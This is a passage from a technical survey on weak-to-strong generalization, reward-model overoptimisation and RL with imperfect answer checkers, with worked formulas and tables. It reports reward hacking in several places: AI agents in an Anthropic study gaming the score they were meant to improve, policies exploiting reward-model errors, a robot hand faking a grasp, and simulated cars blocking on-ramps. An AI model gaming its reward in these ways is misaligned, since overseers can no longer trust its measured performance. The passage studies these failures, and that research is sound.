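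Burns and colleagues found that the standard remedies for noisy labels did little. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which limit how closely a network fits its data, brought no significant improvement, and neither did a loss designed for mislabelled examples. Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when the labels were about 60 percent accurate, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70 to 80 percent.

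### The same error rate with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues tested which mistakes a student copies by varying the kind of error while keeping the error rate fixed. They trained simple linear classifiers on features, the numbers a pretrained model uses internally to represent science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce every one of the supervisor's mistakes, and it ended up barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead produced equally inaccurate labels by flipping true ones at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

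In another test, they flipped the labels of the longest questions. Length is easy to detect, and students overfitted to these labels much faster than to a real weak model's.

The most extreme version added a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's answer and asked the student for its own, so the student could simply copy the answer from the prompt. The average PGR under plain training fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

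Language models at the time were surprisingly bad at imitating their supervisors' real mistakes. Larger students agreed with those mistakes less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Much of the success on the language tasks may therefore depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard for the student to learn.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

The strong pull of cross-entropy on confident predictions that contradict their labels does harm when a strong student is right and its supervisor is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that reinforces the student's own prediction:

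L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, f(x) is the probability the student assigns to "yes", and f_w(x) is the probability the supervisor assigns to it. The term f̂(x) is f(x) rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms add up to cross-entropy with a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂(x). Suppose the right answer is yes, and the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.7. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.2. At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, so training pushes the student up.

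Once α exceeds one half, the target always favours the student's answer, whatever the supervisor's label. For the largest students this happens after about 13 percent of training. The supervisor therefore influences the student mainly early in training, when its labels indicate what the task is. After that, the student becomes more confident in its own answers. The threshold adjusts so that half of each batch counts as yes. Without some balance like this, a student that drifted towards answering yes to everything could train itself further in that direction.

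With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The students also copied fewer of the supervisor's wrong labels, which left fewer errors for early stopping to prevent. When the gap between the models was large, the advantage of early stopping by true labels rather than weak ones fell from 15 points to about 5.

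The loss performed slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. This makes sense because there is less reason to trust a student's answers when it is only slightly more capable than its supervisor, and the loss will entrench the student's existing mistakes. The loss also made results worse on some language datasets, and it suits only tasks with a few possible answers in known proportions. When the student could copy the supervisor's answer simply by reading it, the method's PGR averaged 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original questions. OpenAI called the method a proof of concept with important limitations in its announcement.

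### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved when a student must beat its supervisor. For tasks with numerical answers, they showed that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the student's remaining disagreement with the weak labels after training. All three quantities are average squared differences.

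The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem and treats each possible set of predictions as a point. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. If the truth is also reachable, and the reachable points form a convex set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. For example, if the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the supervisor is 5 from the truth and 4 from the student, the student is 3 from the truth. The supervisor's squared error is then 25, the misfit (the squared distance between student and supervisor) is 16, and the student's squared error is 9.

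The theorem makes no assumption about the supervisor's mistakes, but the size of the gain depends on them, because the student discards only the mistakes it cannot represent. In the science-question test, the student could represent all of them, so this kind of theory would predict little or no gain.

The theorem's other conditions are demanding. The student must be able to represent the true function, and the set of functions it can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Training only a network's last linear layer satisfies the convexity condition, but training the whole network, as Burns and colleagues did, generally does not. The theorem also does not cover classification.

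Charikar and colleagues tested the prediction on artificial data and on chemical properties of molecules, such as solubility, and found that the gain was close to the misfit. To choose among several weak supervisors, they suggest subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error and picking the one with the lowest result. On one dataset this method picked the supervisor with the best student, but that student's error was 1.07, compared with a predicted 0.90. Students of all eight supervisors had higher errors than predicted. A second theorem allows for such shortfalls when data are limited or the student cannot exactly represent the true function.

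When the experimenters swapped the two models, so that the supervisor had the better features, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened without a swap when they pretrained both models on little data, because the larger network then learned worse features. The misfit alone therefore can't show whether a student that disagrees with its supervisor is more accurate or less.

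*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to other losses, including one based on KL divergence averaged over the student's predictions. It too makes no assumption about the weak model. The paper cautions that the gain may be small and that a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

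In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain a student's gain over its weak teacher in classification by comparing each of the teacher's mistakes with similar inputs. Suppose the teacher is a rule that labels any film review containing "incredible" as positive and any containing "horrible" as negative. It mislabels "an incredible waste of two hours" but correctly labels "a horrible waste of two hours". If the student gives a review and its paraphrases the same label, it cannot copy the mistake without also contradicting the teacher's correct label for the paraphrase.

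The same rule shows why the type of student matters. A classifier that only counts words can put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible" and reproduce the rule perfectly, including its mistakes.

Their bound for reviews that the rule labels is

student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 3c/2) + U · 2α / (1 − 2α)

Here D is the student's disagreement with the weak labels, α is now the supervisor's error rate, which must be below one half, and U is the share of reviews with at least one paraphrase that the student labels differently. The expansion constant c measures how widely paraphrases connect correctly labelled reviews to mislabelled ones. If c is 0.5 and a group contains 40 percent of the correctly labelled reviews, at least 20 percent of the mislabelled reviews are paraphrases of reviews in that group. The condition applies only to sufficiently large groups that the student could label correctly.

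If U is zero, the bound is below the supervisor's error rate whenever D is less than 3cα/2. Lang and colleagues measured these quantities on IMDb film reviews, with a linear classifier on pretrained features as the student. The table gives the student's worst results from five runs, along with bounds from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
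| Supervisor's error, α | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Disagreement, D | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The results were consistent with the theory, which allowed for a large improvement on negative reviews but did not guarantee any on positive ones. The student also did better than guessing on reviews containing neither word, which the rule had not labeled; its errors there were 16 and 29 percent.

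This is only one dataset, and the experimenters estimated c with a heuristic because finding the worst group exactly takes too much computation. The condition does at least rule out cases such as a supervisor mislabeling a sarcastic review and every paraphrase of it, where the student has no correct label nearby to correct the mistake with.

### Why early stopping can work

A student that learns slowly may also outperform its supervisor if training is stopped early. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (2025) for two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and only the second is trained. The student had many more units than the supervisor.

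Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give formulas for any stopping time. They break the supervisor's predictions into patterns, from coarse to fine. After training for time t, a very wide student has learned a share

1 − e^(−ψt)

of each pattern, where ψ is larger for coarse patterns. With ψ = 1 for one pattern and 0.01 for another, the student has learned 99 percent of the first and 5 percent of the second at t = 5. By t = 500, it has learned 99 percent of the second as well. If the truth is a coarse pattern and most of the supervisor's errors are fine ones, stopping at t = 5 keeps the truth and leaves out most of the errors. At unlimited t, the student is a copy of its supervisor. This is a plausible picture of the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues observed in real language models, though their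 networks are far more complicated.

Early stopping cannot reduce the student's error below about E², where E is the supervisor's squared error on a scale where predicting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. Suppose the truth is a single pattern and E is 0.1. The supervisor has then learned the pattern at 90 percent of its proper strength. This shortfall contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to its error, and the other 0.09 is scattered error that the student can avoid, so the student can reach about 0.01. But if E is 0.9, the supervisor has learned the pattern at only 10 percent of its proper strength, and the student's error is at least 0.81. Medvedev and colleagues likewise proved that a strong student cannot reach a small error if its supervisor is only slightly better than chance.

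That limit concerns squared error, which penalises a prediction for being too small in magnitude, whereas classification depends only on which side of the threshold the prediction falls. Oliveira and Paquette cite Wu and Sahai (2025), who studied a transition from random guessing to perfect generalisation in a classification model.

These results assume that the supervisor learned from true labels and errs only because it has too few units. A person with a consistent prejudice doesn't fit this assumption, and the prejudice may be a coarse pattern that the student learns as quickly as the truth. If the truth combines coarse and fine patterns, no single stopping time suits them all, and the gain can be smaller. The best stopping time also depends on the supervisor's error and the coarseness of the truth, and a developer without true labels knows neither. For ReLU networks, a common type, Oliveira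 and Paquette also rely on an approximation that they support with simulations but have not proved.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* takes the theory to convolutional networks, with a linear supervisor and a two-layer student.

### Would it work with human supervisors?

Burns and colleagues expected human supervision to be harder, partly because language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so a superhuman model may predict human mistakes very well. The student models in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. The test that included the supervisor's answer in the question suggests how much this could matter.

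"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also raises the problem of leakage from pretraining. GPT-4's pretraining data probably contained answers to many of the benchmark questions in some form, whereas nobody has written down the knowledge that a superhuman model would have. The photo experiment partly addresses this concern, because its student models were trained without labels before they received AlexNet's, and they still recovered about half of the performance gap. But sorting photos into known categories is very different from judging code that no person understands.

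Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels would draw out what the student already knew. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, proved that this is possible in their model of pretraining. But the student models that Medvedev and colleagues studied also beat their supervisors, despite having random features and no pretraining. A positive PGR is therefore weak evidence that a student has drawn on knowledge it already had.

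A more direct experiment used true labels to train a linear classifier on the student's features. The classifier scored 72 percent on average when the student was untouched and 78 percent when the student had first been trained on weak labels, compared with 82 percent for full training on true labels. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to read from the student's features, even where the student's own output was wrong. This suggests using a small set of trusted labels after the weak ones, which is feasible only for tasks that someone can still judge.

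According to Oliveira and Paquette, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that a student inherits its supervisor's errors along the feature directions the two share and reduces them along the others. A company that uses a model to supervise a slightly larger version of the same model may therefore gain less than it would from an equally accurate supervisor with different weaknesses.

### After the first experiments

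EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment but scored each model by the probability that it rates a random positive example above a random negative one. In many cases, the students again scored between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Other researchers have studied students that write answers instead of predicting labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work on step-by-step reasoning and on preference optimisation, which trains a policy to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. In this work the student is a policy, so any mistake it learns affects its behaviour. In the original study, Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of their reward models and did not train a policy against them. They left open whether the reward models would hold up under such training, in which a policy can learn to exploit their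 errors.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an attempt to automate the search for better methods. Two of its researchers first spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. They used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a student with 4 billion, and their best PGR was 0.23. AI agents running Anthropic's Claude models then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours across all agents, and reached 0.97 on a chat dataset at a cost of about $18,000.

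According to gentic.news, the winning method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to a production version of Claude Sonnet. A PGR of 0.97 would nearly solve the problem if it held in settings like this one. In its technical report, Anthropic also described reward hacking, in which the agents gamed the score they were meant to improve in ways it had not anticipated. It concluded that the bottleneck in such research is now designing measures that agents can improve without overfitting to them.

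## Optimising a learned reward model too far

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices, and a language model then trains to raise the reward model's score. Developers had often seen the answers improve for a while and then get worse, even though the score kept rising. A year before the study by Burns and colleagues, another group at OpenAI set out to measure this effect, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

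### A reward model in place of the human judge

Tracking the true quality of the answers throughout training would take a very large number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the human. Whatever score this "gold" model gave an answer counted as its true reward. The experiment had three stages:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same instruction, and the gold model's scores decided which was better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, with a tenth kept back for testing.
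2. A smaller reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict the outcomes. Its score was the observed reward.
3. The experimenters optimised a language model for the observed reward and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest observed reward.

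One of the instructions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers under a small reward model was "A sponge", with an observed reward of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with an observed reward of 0.90 and a true reward of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a slightly higher true reward than the sponge. The true reward changes erratically for a single question as the number of answers grows, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

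### Where the true reward peaks

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the original policy, and used the square root of this, d, as the distance. For best-of-n sampling,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

so choosing from 10 answers gives a KL of 1.4, and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. With the original policy's true reward set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

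best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes the true reward rise faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. At that point, d = α/(2β) and the true reward is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The true reward there is 1.25. Choosing from 60,000 answers instead lowers it to 1.16.

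For reinforcement learning, the slope of the true reward is α − β log d − β, so the reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL of about 20, and the true reward there is 1.8. The reward then declines more gradually than for best-of-n, losing the whole gain at 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice.

In the experiments, reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL to reach its peak. A policy can move a long way in KL through changes that affect neither the true nor the observed reward, so the larger KL doesn't make reinforcement learning safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against observed reward rather than against KL, the two methods looked much more alike.

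The true reward peaked at a higher value with larger reward models. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed with reward model size, so the improvement came from a smaller β. In the example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the peak true reward from 1.8 to 3.1 and moves the peak from a KL of 20 to 106.

More comparisons also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, and four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

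A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

### How choosing the best answer selects for errors

Suppose the true rewards of a model's answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero over all answers, but not over the winners. The best of 100 answers has an observed reward of about 3.5 on average, and only half of that is true reward. The other half is error, because an answer is more likely to win if the reward model happens to overrate it. For bell curves of any width, the share that is true reward is

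Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

Under these assumptions, the true reward still rises as n increases, but by less than the observed reward. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of error therefore cannot explain why the true reward eventually falls.

The true reward can fall if the reward model's largest errors are on bad answers. Suppose the reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly, and the rewards of those answers follow the same bell curve. The remaining answer is a long ramble that the reward model scores at 5, though its true reward is −2.

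| Answers to choose from | Chance that a ramble wins | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |

Gao and colleagues think something like this is mostly responsible for β. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to favour length, and will keep favouring it even after extra length stops helping. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the general problem, which is that the reward model has to extrapolate further from its training data as training moves the policy towards less familiar answers.

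### A small average error allows a large loss

The reward model in the ramble example would do very well in an ordinary test. On answers from the original policy, its root-mean-square error is only 0.22, and its scores correlate with the true rewards at 0.98. Yet choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is slightly worse than picking one at random.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that a better way of choosing cannot always prevent such losses. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the original policy's answers. Let C measure how poorly the original policy π₀ covers a better policy π*, by averaging π*(y)/π₀(y) over the answers y that π* gives. For any method of choosing answers, there are cases where its true reward falls short of the better policy's by at least

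¼ · √(C · ε²)

If the better policy always gives the same answer, and the original policy gives that answer once in 400 attempts, C is 400. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, the loss can then be at least 0.5. A low test error therefore guarantees little about answers that the original policy seldom gives, and strong optimisation favours those answers.

Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They defined the true reward as whether the answer was correct, without using a gold model. Accuracy still rose and then fell as n increased.

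### What a KL penalty achieves

A KL penalty with weight λ has a known best policy, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use to imitate reinforcement learning without training a policy:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r̃(y)/λ)

The policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's observed reward. In the ramble example, a penalty weight of 2 gives rambles a probability of 1 percent and an average true reward of 0.47 across all answers. With a weight of 1, the probability of rambles is 8 percent and the average true reward is 0.75. With a weight of 0.5, they are 75 percent and −1.0. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the average true reward rise and then fall, as increasing n does.

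This agrees with what Gao and colleagues found when they varied the KL penalty in PPO. The true reward depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, so the penalty did no better than stopping training early. At the same KL, a larger penalty raised the observed reward but not the true reward, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

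The penalty can fail more completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

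Suppose one in a million of the original policy's answers has an error of 1,000, and one in a trillion has an error of a million. A new policy that makes the smaller error once in every 1,000 attempts gains 1 point of observed reward on average, at a KL of about 0.006. A policy that makes the larger error once in a million attempts gains the same point at a KL of about 0.00001. By using ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can make its observed reward arbitrarily high while its KL shrinks towards zero. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, the policy's average true reward hardly differs from the original policy's. If the probability of an error instead fell exponentially with its size, such as e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for an error of 1,000, the same gain would require a KL of about 1 however large the errors were.

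The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 from an answer checker, rules them out. But bounding the reward can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues note that an agent trading shares with a bounded reward would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true reward rise without limit. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although those the larger model gave to random text were ambiguous. An automated search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting, since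 producing the best example 1 percent of the time would require a KL of 13 and gain less than 0.03 in reward.

If real errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward. The rambles are an example, because their error is only 7 but always comes with a bad answer. The reward model doesn't even have to overrate bad answers on average. Kwa and colleagues describe one that makes large random errors, averaging zero, on answers with true rewards between −1 and 1, and no errors on other answers. With enough selection, nearly every chosen answer comes from this middle group, so the true reward hardly ever exceeds 1.

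### Charging more for unfamiliar answers

The KL penalty is weak against rambles because it depends on the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y). The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = E[ π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 ], averaged over answers y from π

Both the KL and χ² are averages weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. An answer that becomes 1,000 times as likely has a value of 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average. When best-of-1,000 sampling raises the share of rambling answers from 0.1 percent to 63 percent, those answers contribute about 4 to the KL and 400 to χ².

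Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, used this divergence to prove a lower bound on the true reward. Their theorem assumes that the observed and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under the original policy. Measuring each gain over that policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( observed gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) )

In the ramble example, ρ is 0.98. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 1.1 standard deviations for the best of 10 answers and 1.2 for the best of 100. The actual gains are 1.5 and 2.1. For the best of 1,000, the true reward has collapsed, and the bound is −0.4, so the theorem no longer guarantees a gain. The formula suggests maximising the observed reward minus a penalty on √χ², with a weight of √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the observed reward.

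Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the bound may never rise above zero. The developer also doesn't know ρ. Trusted judges could score a sample of the original policy's answers to estimate it, but a sample of 500 would contain no rambles 61 percent of the time. The estimate would then be 1, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

For tasks with many steps, the theorem compares how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, rather than only their choices in each state, because a small change in those choices can lead to very different states. In one test, a policy saved money by giving diabetes patients slightly less insulin than the original policy did, and their glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range.

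The table gives median true rewards from five training runs, where higher is better. For chat answers, which take a single step, the last two columns would be the same.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
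| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far worse than the one it started from. In the traffic simulation, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, which raised the average speed by keeping other cars off the motorway. For insulin, the choice between KL and chi-squared mattered much less than whether the penalty included the states. For chat, chi-squared was ahead by 0.13, less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. These results also use the best penalty weight of each type, which a developer could not have identified without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of weights.

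Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply the idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the best KL-penalised policy so that λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) serves as the reward of answer y, then adjusts the policy until these rewards predict the recorded preferences. Overoptimisation can still occur without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way at high KL.

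The new method, χPO, changes one line by adding the ratio π(y)/π₀(y) to its logarithm. In χPO's guarantee, the amount of preference data needed to compete with a given policy depends only on that policy's C. Guarantees for methods without this kind of safeguard generally depend on the largest C among all the policies the model could learn. If a good policy has a C of 10 and a useless one has a C of 10,000, χPO's guarantee for competing with the good policy depends on the 10, while the other guarantees generally depend on a value of at least 10,000.

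The guarantee is weak for an excellent policy whose answers are nearly absent from the data. It also assumes that people's choices depend on a score for each answer, through the same formula that T-REX uses to compare recordings. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can have this guarantee for preferences in general, which may, for example, be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

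Chi-squared penalties also work without any training. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues apply one when choosing among sampled answers. With many samples, their method's accuracy on GSM8K levelled off instead of falling. The method still needs a penalty weight, which determines where accuracy levels off.

The KL penalty nevertheless remained the usual choice in this period. Laidlaw and colleagues call it the industry standard in RLHF and say that training language models with it seems to work well in practice.

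### Ensembles and the errors they share

A developer can also train several reward models separately and treat disagreement between them as a possible sign that a high score is an error. Suppose three models score a rambling answer at 5, 1 and −1 and a good answer at 3, 3 and 2. Using only the first model would favour the rambling answer. Averaging the scores favours the good answer by 2.7 to 1.7, and taking the lowest score favours it by 2 to −1. Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, like lowering the estimates for rarely recorded actions in offline reinforcement learning. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average has a similar effect.

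Coste and colleagues tested these combinations in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), again using a gold model for evaluation. An ensemble almost always did better than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, neither pessimistic combination showed overoptimisation, but plain averaging did when 25 percent of the preference labels were wrong. With PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but removed it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty.

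That difference is a reason for some caution about the best-of-n result. The experiments used up to 12,500 answers, which corresponds to a KL of only about 8.4, and PPO can move a policy much further. An ensemble that seems to prevent overoptimisation at that distance may not prevent it at larger ones.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found the same benefit, but also cases that no ensemble fixed. In some of them, every member of the ensemble made similar mistakes. If all three reward models had scored the ramble at 5, for example, there would have been no disagreement to penalise and no lower score to use. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in later training, and both did better than single reward models. This makes sense if many of a reward model's errors come from its pretraining. But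 the members still learn from the same comparisons, so if the people who made those comparisons tended to prefer long answers, all the reward models can learn that preference.

Pretraining several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests an ensemble that needs less, a single network with three separate output layers. When PPO optimised a single reward model, the true reward rose and then fell. The shared network largely prevented the fall. However, its three reward models have nearly all their parameters in common, so they probably share more errors than separately pretrained models do.

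### More comparisons and fresh ones

Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of reward-model size with a simple formula, but not the effect of the amount of data. Four years later, Aouad and colleagues proposed one. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and a policy has M comparisons to learn from and a KL of at most K. No policy can then gain more than

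σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The min{} means that whichever limit is lower determines the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original policy cannot raise the bound, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are better. When M is large, doubling it raises the useful KL by only about log 2, or 0.7.

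They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3-based reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 questions. For each reward model, they found the highest true reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 answers. A straight line in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in these peaks when the labels were accurate, and about 95 to 96 percent when 34 percent of the labels were flipped.

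For the smallest reward model, a straight line in log M fitted about equally well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 percent. The results cover the height of the peak, not the shape of the decline after it. They come from selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without human preferences or trained policies.

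Comparisons may be worth more if developers collect them during training, on the answers that the policy has started to give. In iterated RLHF, people compare the current policy's answers, the reward model trains on the new comparisons, and optimisation resumes. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If α and β stay the same in every round, and k rounds each cover an equal part of the distance d, the true reward rises by

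β · d · log k

compared with a single round. With β at 0.4 and d at 4.5, four rounds would add 2.5 to a true reward of 1.8. That is probably optimistic, and they expected the formula to break down when the rounds become too short.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF in the AlpacaFarm simulation. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences. With some ways of initialising each round's policy, however, the policy often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the gains from retraining diminish over successive rounds.

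Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model only where the judge can recognise the mistake. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and it learned to look as if it were grasping it. If the same people had compared more recordings, they would have rewarded the illusion again. This kind of error cannot appear in experiments where the judge is a gold model, because its score is the true reward by definition.

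## Language models trained with answer checkers that make mistakes

Developers do not need a learned reward model when a program can check the answers, using an answer key for mathematics or tests for code. Training with such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made it popular.

### How a group of marks becomes an update

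DeepSeek-R1 learned with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that is now common in RLVR. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers.
2. The checker marks each answer 1 or 0.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable.

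Suppose the policy writes eight answers and four of them are right. With an accurate checker, the average mark and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If the checker rejects two of the right answers because they are written as 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2, the average falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.43.

| Answers | Advantage, accurate checker | Advantage, two right answers rejected |
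|---|---|---|
| Two right answers, written as in the key | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Two right answers, written differently | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Four wrong answers | −1.00 | −0.58 |

The gap between the average right answer and the average wrong one shrinks from 2 to 1.15. The update still favours right answers on average, but it discourages the two misread right answers as much as the wrong ones.

If every answer in a group gets the same mark, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. A single wrong mark therefore has a large effect in a group whose marks should all be the same. If all eight answers are right but the checker rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38.

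### Which mistakes checkers make

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99 percent of the answers these checkers accept are right, but on average they accept only 86 to 93 percent of right answers. For general science questions, they accept only 35 to 58 percent of right answers. Across four configurations, widely used checking software accepted from 53.8 to 95.2 percent of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the key.

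In their audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were right. This figure can be high even when the checker rejects a much smaller share of all right answers. For example, if a policy is right 80 percent of the time and the checker rejects 14 percent of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, 36 percent of the rejections are mistakes.

Tests for code tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong programs, because a wrong program passes if no test covers the case where it fails. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs proved wrong on inspection. Tests written by a language model can instead be too strict. In one audit, 61.9 percent of such tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

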